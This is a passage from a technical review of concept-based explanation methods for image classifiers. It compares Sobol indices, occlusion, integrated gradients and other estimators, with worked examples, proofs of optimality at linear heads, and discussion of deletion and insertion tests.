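where V̂ is the variance of the outputs from table P. Rows P_j and R_j⁽ⁱ⁾ agree on every concept except i, so any difference between their outputs comes from changing concept i. For two independent draws of the same quantity, the average squared difference is twice the variance. Halving it gives the variance due to concept i with the others held fixed, and averaging over rows averages over the levels of the others, as the definition demands.

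Suppose the first mask in P is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the first in Q is (0.25, 0.75, 0.75). In the running example, the starting logit is 2. Replacing only A's entry with the one from Q changes the logit to 0.5, replacing only B's changes it to 3, and replacing only C's changes it to 0. The squared differences from the starting logit are 2.25, 1 and 4. These can be compared fairly because each entry moved by 0.25. In other rows, one concept's entry may move much more than another's, so a fair comparison requires averaging over rows.

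The first-order index takes almost no extra computation, since it comes from comparing Q with R⁽ⁱ⁾, which have only column i in common. Running all the tables takes N(k + 2) evaluations. Fel and colleagues used 32 designs in their comparison of concept scores, so 25 concepts need 32 × 27 = 864 runs of the head per image. The total index doesn't use the outputs from Q, so computing it alone needs only 832 runs. Occlusion needs 26. For the pixel method, the same formula gives 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs, each through the whole network.

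With only 32 designs, a linear head and ordinary random masks, the numerator of each index would have a standard error of about 21% of its value. An error of that size is harmless when one concept scores 0.55 and another 0.14, but it could easily reverse the order of two concepts that score 0.10 and 0.12. Error in V̂ matters less because all the concepts in an image share the same V̂, so it cannot change their order.

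To improve on this, CRAFT uses quasi-Monte Carlo sampling. Random points in a cube tend to clump and leave gaps. A low-discrepancy sequence spreads the points more evenly, so averages over them converge faster if the function is reasonably smooth. The sequence CRAFT uses is called a Sobol sequence, after the same mathematician as the indices, but it predates them by a quarter of a century and has many other uses. Bhusal and colleagues and *COCKATIEL* (2023), which applies CRAFT's approach to text, both use the Jansen estimator with this kind of sampling.

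The evidence on how quickly Sobol scores converge comes from tests on pixels rather than concepts. In the 2021 paper, Fel and colleagues used 500 images and a 7-by-7 grid to compare each method's heatmaps from fewer runs with its own heatmaps from 10,000 runs. After 1,000 runs the rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE, which averages outputs over random masks. After 7,000 it was 0.97 for Sobol and 0.73 for RISE. These figures measure how soon a method settles, not whether it settles on the right answer. The greying test measures quality more directly. Its score fell from 0.151 with 4 designs to 0.123 with 16 and 0.121 with 32, so most of the improvement came by 16. CRAFT's 25 concepts are fewer than the 49 or 121 cells in these tests, which suggests that 32 designs are enough to find the leading concepts. Concepts with close scores further down the ranking are worth rescoring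 with more designs.

### What the index becomes with a linear head

At the penultimate layer none of this sampling is necessary. Fel and colleagues derive formulas for seven other scores at this layer but leave out the Sobol index, although it takes only a few lines. Write c_i = u_i (v_i · w) for the contribution of concept i. The masked logit is

Y = b + M_1c_1 + M_2c_2 + … + M_kc_k

The masks are independent, so the variances of the terms add, and a uniform variable on [0, 1] has variance 1/12:

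Var(Y) = (1/12)(c_1² + c_2² + … + c_k²)

Varying M_i alone produces a variance of c_i²/12 at every setting of the others. Dividing one by the other,

S_i = S_i^T = c_i² / (c_1² + c_2² + … + c_k²)

The first-order and total indices are equal because a sum has no interactions between its terms. The total indices therefore add up to 1, and neither the bias nor the length of the concept vectors affects them.

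| Concept | Contribution | Squared contribution | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 36 | 0.31 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 0.14 |
| C | −8 | 64 | 0.55 |

Squaring removes the sign, as it did with HSIC, so concept C comes first although it lowers the logit.

At this layer, then, Sobol indices lose their main advantage but keep their main drawback. CRAFT uses 864 runs to estimate a number that can be calculated exactly from 25 contributions and contains less information than they do. The same is true if the cut is made just before global average pooling, as the Xplique documentation by Fel and colleagues strongly recommends, because averaging keeps the head linear. Interactions reappear if the output is a probability instead of a logit, or if the cut is early enough that the head contains nonlinear layers.

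Because Sobol indices square contributions, splitting a concept lowers its combined score. Suppose that NMF is run with one more concept and splits A into two halves that each contribute 3. The classifier hasn't changed, and the halves still contribute 6 between them. But their squares are 9 each, compared with 36 for A, so each half gets 9/98, or 0.09, and together they get 0.18 instead of 0.31. Concept B, at 0.16, now ranks above either half. Any measure would give each half a lower score than A, but adding the halves' Sobol indices doesn't recover A's score, as adding their contributions does. A low index may therefore mean only that the dictionary splits a theme across several concepts. Giving similar concepts a common mask before dismissing them helps check for this, and here it restores the 0.31.

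### Putting the sign back

The 2021 paper already recognized that the index doesn't distinguish support from opposition. Fel and colleagues proposed a signed version that borrows the direction from occlusion:

signed score_i = S_i^T × sign(output for the full input − output without i)

For concepts A, B and C, this gives 0.31, 0.14 and −0.55, and it requires one extra run per concept and one for the full input. The signed score works poorly when concepts can replace each other. Occlusion gives both concepts of the police van zero, so their signed scores are also zero, a failure that the total index avoids.

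In their tests, the signed version's results varied by task. On single-object ImageNet images, it did worse than the plain index in the greying test (0.145 against 0.121 on the ResNet50V2). A second test measured how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on the right object in pictures that could contain several. On one dataset, the signed version did slightly better with both networks. On the other, it raised the score from 87.7% to 89.8% with one network and lowered it from 89.6% to 86.7% with the other. It was clearly better for film reviews, where a critic may praise the acting but criticize the plot. Fel and colleagues recommend the signed version for images with several kinds of object and the plain index for images with one.

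That advice doesn't apply as well to concepts. It assumes that in a picture of one object, whatever changes the score most is usually the object itself. Even for such pictures, a dictionary can contain concepts that oppose the class. In the beagle dictionary of Visser and colleagues, for example, one concept pushed the output towards foxhound. CRAFT still uses the unsigned index. At the penultimate layer, the sign is just that of v_i · w, which takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

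### The choice of masks and baseline

A Sobol index depends on both the head and the distribution of its inputs. *Importance sampling for Sobol’ indices estimation* (Boucharif, Morio and Rochet, 2025) therefore starts from a "reference input distribution". In engineering, that distribution may come from measurements, such as the known spread of a material's strength. CRAFT has no such measurements for its masks, so its uniform distribution is a convention.

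With a linear head, the convention is harmless because any distribution gives the same result if it is the same for every concept: its variance cancels from the formula. With a nonlinear head, the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that each mask, instead of fading its concept, removes it entirely with a probability of 5% and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For the "either is enough" head, the total indices rise from 0.6 to 0.95, since the output now changes only when both concepts are removed, and nearly all the variance comes from their interaction. For the "both are necessary" head, they fall from 0.6 to 0.51, so these sparse masks distinguish two heads that uniform masks could not.

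Uniform masks also produce activations far from that of the image being explained, halving each coefficient on average. The chance that all 25 concepts keep at least half their strength is one in 33.6 million, so in practically every run the head receives an activation that is much weaker than the real one and mixes the concepts differently. If the head behaves differently on such activations, the index measures that behaviour rather than its behaviour on the original image.

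An experiment with text suggests that this is a practical concern. Words can't be faded, so in the 2021 paper Fel and colleagues kept a word if its mask entry exceeded 0.5 and deleted it otherwise, which removed about half of each film review. They then deleted the words of 1,000 sentences in order of importance and tracked a BERT language model's performance (again, lower is better). The plain index scored 0.662, the signed one 0.598, and simple occlusion 0.531. Fel and colleagues attribute the weaker Sobol results to the frequent removal of critical words. When they lowered the threshold to 0.05, which deleted far fewer words, the Sobol result improved to 0.527 with the same classifier and formula.

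The baseline is a second convention. In full, the scaled coefficient is

u_i M_i + (1 − M_i)μ

and CRAFT sets μ to zero. A faded concept thus moves towards absence. One could also let it move towards some ordinary level, to ask what is unusual about the image. If the baseline in the running example were 2 for every concept, then A, whose coefficient is exactly 2, would never change and would score 0. B and C would score 0.5 each. Zero has one advantage over any other common value, which is that it means absence for every concept, whatever the length of its vector. The drawback is that when many masks are small at once, the head receives something close to an activation of all zeros, and few photographs produce that.

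### Concepts that occur together

Dividing the variance this way assumes that the inputs are independent, and CRAFT satisfies this assumption by drawing the mask entries independently. But concepts in photographs tend to occur together, such as a dog's muzzle and ears, or a jersey and the player's arms. Masking them independently produces activations for combinations such as a dog with ears but no muzzle, which may never have appeared in the network's training data.

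Even where the head behaves sensibly on such activations, the index may not measure what a user wants to know. For example, a linear head might have three concepts with contributions of 5, −5 and 1. Independent masks give them indices of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. If the first two always rise and fall together in real images, their effects cancel, and all the variation in the logit comes from the third. A common mask for the first two would give the pair an index of 0 and the third concept an index of 1. The indices from independent masks describe how the head is built, while those from the common mask describe how its output varies across real images. Both are legitimate, but anyone who reports that a concept "accounts for half the variance" should make clear that the variance was produced by an artificial experiment.

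Estimating the indices from the coefficients as they vary across real images would avoid the artificial combinations, but the concepts would then be correlated and the variance would no longer split into separate terms. CNRS's *ANR Project*, a description of a French research programme that runs from 2025 to 2029, lists how to account for dependence between inputs and how to distinguish its effects from those of interaction among the fundamental open issues in sensitivity analysis and explainable AI. In the meantime, masking groups of concepts together is a workable check. Someone has to choose the groups, and the correlations between the concepts' coefficients are a reasonable guide.

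### From images to a class

The description so far covers a single image, but Fel and colleagues' Xplique library can also compute the importance of concepts over the whole set of images from which CRAFT extracted them. In their separate CRAFT package, the user supplies the images and the number of the logit to explain. The logit can belong to a different class from the one used to build the dictionary, so a user can also measure how much the concepts of a beagle matter to the foxhound score.

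The formula in the CRAFT paper is written for a whole matrix of coefficients and doesn't specify how to combine the images. The simplest way is to compute k indices for each image and average them across images. This gives every image the same weight, since its indices are shares of its own variance. The alternative is to add up the variances across images before dividing, which gives more weight to images whose logit varies more. For example, with a linear head, two concepts might contribute 6 and 2 in one image, which gives indices of 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 and 3 in another, which gives 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging the indices gives both concepts 0.5, while adding the squares first gives 37/50 and 13/50, or 0.74 and 0.26. The plain average seems better for describing the typical image of a class, although it gives an image in which hardly anything affects the logit as much weight as one in which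 the concepts are decisive.

With a nonlinear head, a concept may support the class in some images and oppose it in others. Signed contributions would partly cancel when averaged, but Sobol indices don't because they are never negative. A concept can therefore have a high importance score for the class even if it helps in half the images and hurts in the other half.

When Xplique plots the concepts of a single image, by default it orders them by their importance for the class rather than for that image. To explain a single mistake, such as the astronaut, the user has to request the local order.

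## Which estimators are favored when extraction is treated as dictionary learning and importance as attribution?

For concepts A, B and C, Sobol indices rank C first, the plain gradient ranks B first, and several other estimators rank A first. Fel and colleagues (2023) propose a standard for choosing between them. They argue that all the main extraction methods solve the same dictionary-learning problem, and that scoring the resulting concepts is the same kind of task as scoring pixels, so tests devised for pixel scores also apply to concept scores. They prove that at the penultimate layer, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible result on three of these tests.

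### One problem, four constraints

Dictionary learning means finding a set of vectors whose weighted sums approximate the data. If the activations are the rows of a matrix G, every method looks for coefficients U and concept vectors V that

minimize ‖G − UVᵀ‖²

The methods differ only in what they allow U and V to be.

| Method | Constraint | How it rebuilds an activation |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (used in ACE) | Each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | As the centre of the nearest cluster |
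| PCA (an option in ICE) | VᵀV = I, so the concept vectors are perpendicular and have length 1 | As a sum in which coefficients may be negative |
| NMF (used in CRAFT and ICE) | U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 | As a sum of parts, with no subtraction |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes U from G, with at most s nonzero coefficients per row | As a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary that may be very large |

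To see the effect of each constraint, suppose three crops show fur, grass, and fur on grass, with activations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), and the dictionary can hold two concepts.

K-means has to put two of the three crops into one cluster. The total squared error is lowest, at 8, when it merges the mixed crop with one of the others, which gives centres such as (4, 2) and (0, 4). Fel and colleagues see an advantage in this restriction because it keeps rebuilt activations close to real ones. The drawback is that no crop can be assigned two concepts.

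NMF rebuilds all three crops exactly, which it can do only with vectors along (1, 0) for fur and (0, 1) for grass. The mixed crop contains both.

PCA also reconstructs the crops exactly, but its vectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). These represent "fur and grass together" and "fur minus grass", and the grass crop has a negative amount of the second. No other method has a lower reconstruction error for a given number of concepts. But because PCA permits subtraction, its reconstructions can have negative entries, which a ReLU layer never produces. Fel and colleagues add that PCA may miss a dog's head if every picture of the class contains one, since a constant feature adds nothing to the variance. This applies when PCA is run the usual way, with the average activation subtracted first, but not to the objective above, which doesn't subtract the average.

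A sparse autoencoder limited to one nonzero coefficient would need three vectors to rebuild all three crops, including one for "fur on grass" as a separate concept. Such dictionaries usually have enough vectors to do this. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) uses far more dictionary vectors than the activation has entries and keeps only the largest coefficients for each part of the image. The network computes the coefficients directly, so a new image doesn't require solving a least-squares problem.

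Fel and colleagues say that all known methods fit this scheme. That is a little too broad, because TCAV's vectors come from labelled examples, and the method of Bhusal and colleagues adds a penalty for changed predictions to the reconstruction error. But the argument about importance requires only that the rebuilt activation be a weighted sum of concept vectors, which is true of all these methods except TCAV. The constraints determine which concepts there are to score, but the proof holds under any constraints, even with PCA's negative coefficients.

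### Coefficients in place of pixels

A pixel attribution method treats the classifier as a function of many numbers and gives each number a score. Once the dictionary is fixed, the function

u → h(uVᵀ)

also takes a list of numbers, the k concept coefficients, and returns a logit. Any attribution method that works on pixels can therefore work on concepts. From this viewpoint the older concept scores were attribution methods all along. TCAV uses the gradient, as the earliest pixel heatmaps did, and *Sparks of Explainability* accordingly describes it as the saliency method of concept attribution. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which Fel and colleagues had first applied to image regions.

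Overlapping concept vectors create a problem for attribution that pixels do not. If one of the concepts were actually removed from an image, the other's coefficient would probably change too, but attribution holds the other coefficients fixed.

### Three tests of a score

All three tests remove concepts by setting their coefficients to zero and then run the head on what remains.

C-Deletion removes concepts one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the output after each removal. Its result is the area under the curve of these outputs. Lower is better, because removing the most important concepts first should make the output fall early.

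C-Insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts one at a time, again starting with the highest score. Here a larger area is better. (The main text of the paper says that concepts enter in increasing order of importance, but the proof in its appendix adds the highest first, and the test makes sense only that way.)

C-μFidelity uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It draws random sets S of m concepts and computes

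μF = correlation between Σ φ_i over i in S and h(uVᵀ) − h(u₋S Vᵀ)

Here φ_i is the score of concept i, and u₋S is u with the coefficients in S set to zero. A value of 1 means that the summed scores predict the drop in output perfectly, up to scale and an additive constant.

In the running example, the contributions are 6, 4 and −8 and the bias is 1, so the logit starts at 3 and ends at 1 whatever order the concepts are deleted in.

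| Order | Logit during deletion | Area | Logit during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (signed contribution) | 3, −3, −7, 1 | −8 | 1, 7, 11, 3 | 20 |
| B, A, C (plain gradient) | 3, −1, −7, 1 | −6 | 1, 5, 11, 3 | 18 |
| C, A, B (Sobol) | 3, 11, 5, 1 | 18 | 1, −7, −1, 3 | −6 |

Each area is measured under straight lines joining points one unit apart. Deleting the concepts in random order would give an average area of 6. The Sobol order does far worse than chance, and only one of the six possible orders does worse.

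### What the scores become with a linear head

The logit is b + c_1 + … + c_k, where c_i is again the contribution u_i (v_i · w). Adding one unit of concept i changes the logit by v_i · w from any starting point, so gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all equal c_i for any linear head, as they did for A, B and C. When RISE scores concept i, it keeps that concept at full strength and every other concept at half strength on average. The score is therefore b + c_i + ½ Σ c_j over the other concepts, which equals ½c_i plus a term that is the same for every concept.

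The published formula for integrated gradients, repeated in *Sparks of Explainability*, is ½c_i, but the factor of ½ comes from an error in the derivation. Integrated gradients use the slope of the head at points along the path, and that slope doesn't depend on the position t. The derivation instead differentiates the head's output at tu with respect to u, which introduces a factor of t, and the average of t between 0 and 1 is ½. The correct score is c_i. Scores from integrated gradients must add up to the difference between the logit and its value at the baseline, which in the example is 3 − 1 = 2. The contributions c_i add up to 2, but the published formula gives a total of 1. Because the error halves every score, it doesn't affect the ranking or any correlation, and the theorems still hold.

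| Estimator | Score with a linear head |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion | c_i |
| RISE | ½c_i + constant |
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | v_i · w |
| VarGrad | 0 |
| Sobol index | c_i² / (c_1² + … + c_k²) |
| HSIC with linear kernels and each concept present half the time | c_i² / 16 |

Shapley values belong in the first row, although the paper doesn't consider them. If they divide up the logit, a concept adds c_i regardless of the order in which concepts are added, so its Shapley value, which is the average over all orders, is also c_i.

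### Why four estimators are optimal

The proof for C-μFidelity is shorter. Removing the concepts in S lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions. Every set has the same size m, so if every score has the form αc_i + β, with α positive, the summed score of the set is α times that drop plus the constant mβ. The summed score therefore increases linearly with the drop, and their correlation is 1, the maximum.

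The fixed set size matters for RISE because each RISE score includes a constant, which is added once for every concept in a set. If the test mixed sets of different sizes, the constant would add more to the sums of larger sets. In the example, removing A alone lowers the logit by 6, and A's RISE score is 5. Removing all three concepts lowers the logit by only 2, but their RISE scores sum to 7. The other three estimators have no such constant and would keep their perfect correlation.

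Suppose a C-Deletion order removes a concept with a smaller contribution immediately before one with a larger contribution. Swapping the two lowers the logit after the first of the two deletions and leaves it unchanged at every other step, so the area decreases. Such swaps are possible until the contributions run from largest to smallest, so that order has the smallest area. By the same argument with the signs reversed, it has the largest area for C-Insertion.

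Fel and colleagues reach this result through matroids, mathematical structures in which a greedy procedure always succeeds. A greedy procedure takes the best available item at each step and never undoes a choice. It often fails in other settings because the best single item may not belong to the best pair. But when a set's value is the sum of its members' values, and any set of a given size is allowed, the two highest-valued concepts always form the best pair. A single ordering of the concepts can then be the best at every step.

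The theorem also states a general condition, that a score is optimal for deletion and insertion if c_i ≥ c_j always implies φ_i ≥ φ_j. As written, this condition is too weak, because VarGrad satisfies it by giving every concept a score of zero, which doesn't determine the order of deletion. A strictly larger contribution must get a strictly larger score. The four named estimators meet this stricter condition, so the result still holds for them.

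However, this result is about exact formulas, and RISE estimates its averages from random masks. With few masks, it may rank two concepts of similar importance in the wrong order. Fel and colleagues use integrated gradients at the penultimate layer, although gradient times input would give the same scores there with less computation.

### Why gradients and Sobol indices miss out

The plain gradient leaves out the coefficient, so it can rank highest a concept that the image doesn't contain, even though deleting that concept has no effect. The error is small in the running example, where the gradient only swaps A and B and has a C-μFidelity of 0.96 for sets of two concepts.

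Sobol indices include the coefficient but square the contribution, which removes its sign. In the example, their C-μFidelity is −0.85 because the concept with the highest index is the one whose removal raises the logit.

If no contribution is negative, squaring preserves their order, so Sobol indices match the four best estimators on deletion and insertion. They still fall short of a perfect C-μFidelity, because the squares are not proportional to the contributions. For contributions of 6, 4 and 1, the correlation is 0.98 with sets of either one or two concepts. Whether any contributions are negative depends on the dictionary and the class, and with NMF this can be checked from the signs of v_i · w.

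The signed Sobol index, which takes its sign from occlusion, also meets the stricter condition. A signed square rises whenever the contribution rises, so the scores of 0.31, 0.14 and −0.55 give the order A, B, C. With a linear head, the Sobol index therefore fails on deletion and insertion only because it loses the sign. HSIC with linear kernels fails for the same reason, and adding the sign from occlusion fixes it too.

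### How far the proof reaches

The proof concerns a single logit, and readers often care about a probability or about which class wins. Suppose that a picture of a beagle contains two concepts, a muzzle and ears:

| | Beagle logit | Foxhound logit |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 5 | 6 |
| Ears | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

If these are the only two classes, the probability of "beagle" is 0.88. The muzzle contributes most to the beagle logit, so the optimal deletion order removes it first. This lowers the beagle logit from 8 to 3, but it also lowers the foxhound logit from 6 to 0, so the probability of "beagle" rises to 0.95. Removing the ears instead would have lowered the probability to 0.27 and changed the predicted class.

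With two classes, this is easy to fix. The difference between the logits is also a linear function of the coefficients, with weights w_beagle − w_foxhound, and the probability rises whenever the difference does. Ranking the concepts by their contribution to the difference (3 for the ears, −1 for the muzzle) is therefore optimal for the probability. With a thousand classes, no single set of weights has this property, but a user can still choose the rival class that matters most and explain the logit difference from that class. This is close to what Visser and colleagues did with beagles and foxhounds.

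The proof also needs a linear head, as Fel and colleagues stress. Suppose that a police van's score is

output = max(lettering, roof lights) + 0.4 × wheels

and that all three coefficients are 1. Occlusion gives the lettering and the lights zero and the wheels 0.4, so the wheels go first and the output runs 1.4, 1, 1, 0. Deleting the lettering, the lights and then the wheels gives 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0, which has a smaller area. The best single deletion is the wheels, but the best pair is the lettering and the lights, so a greedy choice fails. Shapley values of ½, ½ and 0.4 would have found the better order in this case, though nothing guarantees that they will in others.

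One response is to build a network whose logit splits into exact contributions at every layer. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this with B-cos layers, which multiply each weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. For any given image, such a network acts as a linear map whose weights depend on that image. *FaCT* also predicts from the reconstructed activation, so no reconstruction error is left unaccounted for.

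The theorem does not apply to B-cos networks, even though their contributions are exact, because deleting a concept changes the effective weights. For example, consider a B-cos unit with weights (1, 0), whose output is the weighted sum times the cosine between its inputs and weights. If two concepts supply inputs of 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The second concept contributes zero, yet removing it raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. With a linear head, removing a concept that contributes zero would have no effect. Support for using these contributions to choose which concepts to delete is therefore experimental. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered both the top logit and the overall accuracy of their network more sharply than deleting them in order of saliency or Sobol indices, especially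 at earlier layers.

Another assumption is that an absent concept has a coefficient of zero. An estimator is optimal only if it represents absence the same way the tests do. Suppose the tests moved each deleted coefficient to 3 instead of zero, as a stand-in for its usual level. In the running example, this would raise the logit by 3 for A, by 8 for B and by 2 for C, so the best deletion order would become C, A, B. Occlusion and integrated gradients would produce this order if they used the same baseline, and so would RISE if its masks moved coefficients towards 3. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, so it would no longer be optimal.

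The residual matters less for the ranking. The tests run the head on uVᵀ instead of the original activation, but with a linear head, adding the residual back shifts the logit by the same amount at every step, so the best order doesn't change. How the shift affects the trustworthiness of the scores is a separate question.

### Do the tests presuppose the answer?

With a linear head, a concept's contribution is how much the logit falls when the concept's coefficient is set to zero. C-Deletion measures how fast the logit falls as coefficients are set to zero, so it is unsurprising that contribution scores best on this metric.

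Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, examine this circularity for scores that rate the words of a text. They say that an explanation solves a test if no other explanation does better on it, and they point out that occlusion solves two published tests by definition. One checks whether removing the top word changes the predicted class. The other ranks the words by the effect of removing each one alone and compares this ranking with that of the scores. Occlusion scores are those effects, so the rankings agree perfectly. More generally, they argue that any test of importance defines an explanation, the one that does best on it, and that any explanation defines a test, such as closeness to its scores.

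A similar test can be built for Sobol indices by scaling all the concepts by random amounts, as CRAFT does, then freezing them at full strength one at a time and measuring how much the logit still varies. A good order should remove the variation quickly. In the running example, the variance starts at 116/12, or 9.67. Freezing in the Sobol order C, A, B reduces it to 4.33, 1.33 and 0, while the order A, B, C reduces it to 6.67, 5.33 and 0. The swapping argument, with c_i² in place of c_i, proves that the Sobol order is the best possible here. A theorem that Sobol indices are optimal at the penultimate layer under this test would be just as true as the one by Fel and colleagues.

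The theorems therefore can't settle whether importance should mean support for the class or influence in either direction. Signed support seems the more natural meaning for someone who wants to know why the classifier chose a class, and C-Deletion is a reasonable test of it. But C-Deletion is the wrong test for finding which concepts the logit is sensitive to at all. Bhusal and colleagues use a variant that ranks concepts by the absolute value of their scores and tracks accuracy instead of a logit. Taking absolute values doesn't change their Sobol scores, which are never negative. Applied to contributions, though, this variant would delete the concept that counts most against a class along with those that support it, which can keep the prediction correct for a while.

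Once someone has chosen a test, the theorem is still useful because it shows that no further search is necessary. Zhou and Shah show how much a search can gain when the function is not linear. They used a language model that classifies film-review sentences, and two tests close to deletion and insertion. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in output as the top words are removed, and sufficiency is the average gap that remains as the top words are put back. (Zhu and Luo cite strong results on both as evidence that their concepts are faithful.) Zhou and Shah searched for the order with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using a beam search that builds the order word by word and keeps the 100 most promising beginnings.

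| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 |
| LIME (fits a linear model near the input) | 0.649 |
| SHAP (estimates Shapley values) | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 |
| Gradient size | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.006 |

Occlusion and integrated gradients are optimal with a linear head, but they reached only about two thirds of the best known value when the function was a whole language model. A head with a few nonlinear layers falls somewhere between the two. For such a head, one could search directly for the explanation that scores best, especially since 25 concepts is close to the 19 words in this experiment's average sentence. An explanation tuned to one test may score well only because of quirks in that test. Zhou and Shah found little sign of this, and the searched explanations also did well on average on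 several other tests. But those tests mostly rest on the same idea, that removing an important feature should have a large effect. Zhou and Shah conclude that explanations should be shown to be useful for some further task.

### Mean contributions in a study of DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the 2023 theorem in a much larger analysis of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. The model divides an image into patches and computes an activation of 768 numbers for each patch and for a few extra positions that don't belong to any patch. To apply the model to a task, researchers leave it unchanged and train a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers. The probe is a linear head, so the theorem's conditions can be met.

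The dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 concepts, of which at most about eight are active at each position. A further constraint keeps every concept vector within the range of mixtures of real activations, which makes the dictionary more stable between runs. Trained on 1.4 million ImageNet images, it accounts for over 88% of the variation in the activations. The importance of concept i for one output of a probe is

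(mean of u_i over all positions and images) × (v_i · w)

This measure is the mean coefficient times the readout alignment, which is how much the concept vector points in the direction of the probe's weights. It equals the mean contribution. Fel and colleagues (2025) present it as optimal for linear heads, citing the 2023 result.

The swapping argument for a single activation extends to averages. Deleting a concept everywhere lowers the average output by the concept's mean contribution. Ranking concepts by mean contribution therefore gives the best single order for lowering the average output, though a different order may be better for a particular image.

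By this measure, classification drew on a wide range of concepts, while segmentation (labelling each part of an image) and depth estimation used narrower groups. Fel and colleagues think this is probably because the classification probe has more independent outputs. The 50 most important segmentation concepts all followed object outlines. The most important depth concepts responded to perspective lines, shadows, or changes between fine and coarse texture.

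For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three concepts was of a kind called "Elsewhere", with high coefficients on the patches around the animal and low coefficients on the animal itself. The concept still depended on the animal. It disappeared when the animal was removed from the picture, and when random parts of the image were masked 8,000 times, masking the animal affected the concept most. The importance score therefore correctly showed that the probe uses the concept, but interpreting the concept as background would have been wrong.

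Averaging over a whole dataset also favors concepts that are always present. The dictionary contains three such concepts, which encode whether a patch lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom. If one of them adds 2 to a class's average output in every image, its mean contribution is four times that of a concept that adds 50 in one image out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. Deleting the constant concept would lower the average output more, so the ranking is optimal in the sense of the theorem. But a constant works like a bias, and it cannot explain why one image scores higher than another. Subtracting a concept's mean contribution over all images from its mean over the images of a class would remove the constant part and leave the part specific to that class.

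## What do deletion and insertion tests show?

At the penultimate layer, ordering concepts by their contributions gives the best possible deletion and insertion curves, so finding the best order doesn't require an experiment. With a nonlinear head, only experiments can show which estimator orders the concepts best. In published experiments, Sobol indices do well in one test and badly in another, and each test compares them with different estimators.

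### Sobol indices against TCAV

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues tested their Sobol indices on a ResNet50V2, using 100,000 random ImageNet images for each of five seeds. They extracted concepts with NMF and ranked them by Sobol index and, separately, by TCAV score. Starting from the top of each ranking, they removed concepts, or added them to an empty reconstruction, and tracked the logit of the predicted class. With the Sobol ranking, the logit fell faster as they removed concepts and rose faster as they added them. The same was true when they replaced NMF with PCA, ICA (independent component analysis) or RCA, three other ways of factorizing the activations.

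TCAV is a weak baseline in this test because at the penultimate layer it gives every concept a score of 0 or 1. If 20 of 25 concepts support the class, those 20 are tied and their order of deletion is arbitrary. TCAV is weaker still with PCA, because a concept with a positive slope lowers the logit wherever its coefficient is negative. The test shows that Sobol indices order concepts better than TCAV's count of signs does. It did not include occlusion or integrated gradients, so it doesn't show that Sobol indices justify their extra computation over occlusion.

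The Sobol indices' better results than TCAV's still suggest that concepts that count strongly against the class are uncommon when the dictionary comes from images that the network assigns to the class. If real dictionaries contained many such concepts, Sobol indices would probably have done worse than TCAV. In the example with concepts A, B and C, TCAV correctly ranks C last because it counts against the class, while the Sobol index ranks it first and produces a very poor deletion curve.

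### Eight estimators on a ResNet50

Fel and colleagues compared more estimators in their 2023 paper, covering eight of the nine that they define. They measured C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity after each of four blocks of a ResNet50, using ten ImageNet classes. They published the results as curves, without a table of scores, and their written conclusion is that the average of the eight estimators improved towards the end of the network.

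For the last layer, algebra shows which gaps between the curves should be large. Suppose that concept i is the r_i-th to go. Its contribution c_i stays in the logit for the first r_i − 1 steps and falls to zero over the next one. The area under the deletion curve is therefore

area = kb + Σ c_i (r_i − ½)

For the order A, B, C in the running example, this gives 3 + 3 + 6 − 20 = −8, as before.

The curves of the four optimal estimators must coincide at this layer, apart from sampling error in RISE. Misordering concepts with similar contributions barely affects the curve, because swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the area under it only by the difference between their contributions, such as 0.1 for contributions of 1.0 and 0.9. Sampling noise in a Sobol index can therefore misorder many minor concepts without visibly changing the curve.

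A misplaced opposing concept is much easier to see. Moving a concept with a contribution of −1 from last to first among 25 adds 24 to the area. It also delays every other deletion by one step, which adds the sum of the other contributions. A wide gap in area between occlusion and an unsigned score such as Sobol or HSIC would therefore suggest that the dictionary contains opposing concepts. A narrow gap would be weak evidence that two estimators agree about individual concepts.

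In earlier blocks the head is nonlinear, so this formula no longer applies, and estimators that agree at the last layer can give different results. The deletion and insertion curves are then the only evidence about which estimator is better. They cover only ten classes on one network, which is limited evidence for choosing between estimators whose curves are close together.

### Logit, probability or accuracy

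Removing the beagle's muzzle lowered the beagle logit but raised the probability of "beagle", so the same deletion can count as a success or a failure depending on which output is measured. Accuracy is coarser than either measure because it changes only when the top-scoring class changes. If the correct class's logit is ahead by 5, the prediction stays correct whether the two concepts removed narrow the gap by 3 and by 1 or have no effect.

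An explanation can predict a classifier's top class accurately even when its concept importances are wrong. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) demonstrates this with a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. Kumar and Ahuja built a perfect explanation from the network's last layer. For each class, the direction of the weight vector was the concept and its length was the importance. They then replaced the lengths with random numbers and used the explanation to predict the network's output. The top class still matched the network's in 97.5% of cases, but the predicted probabilities were off by 0.862 on a scale from 0 to 1.

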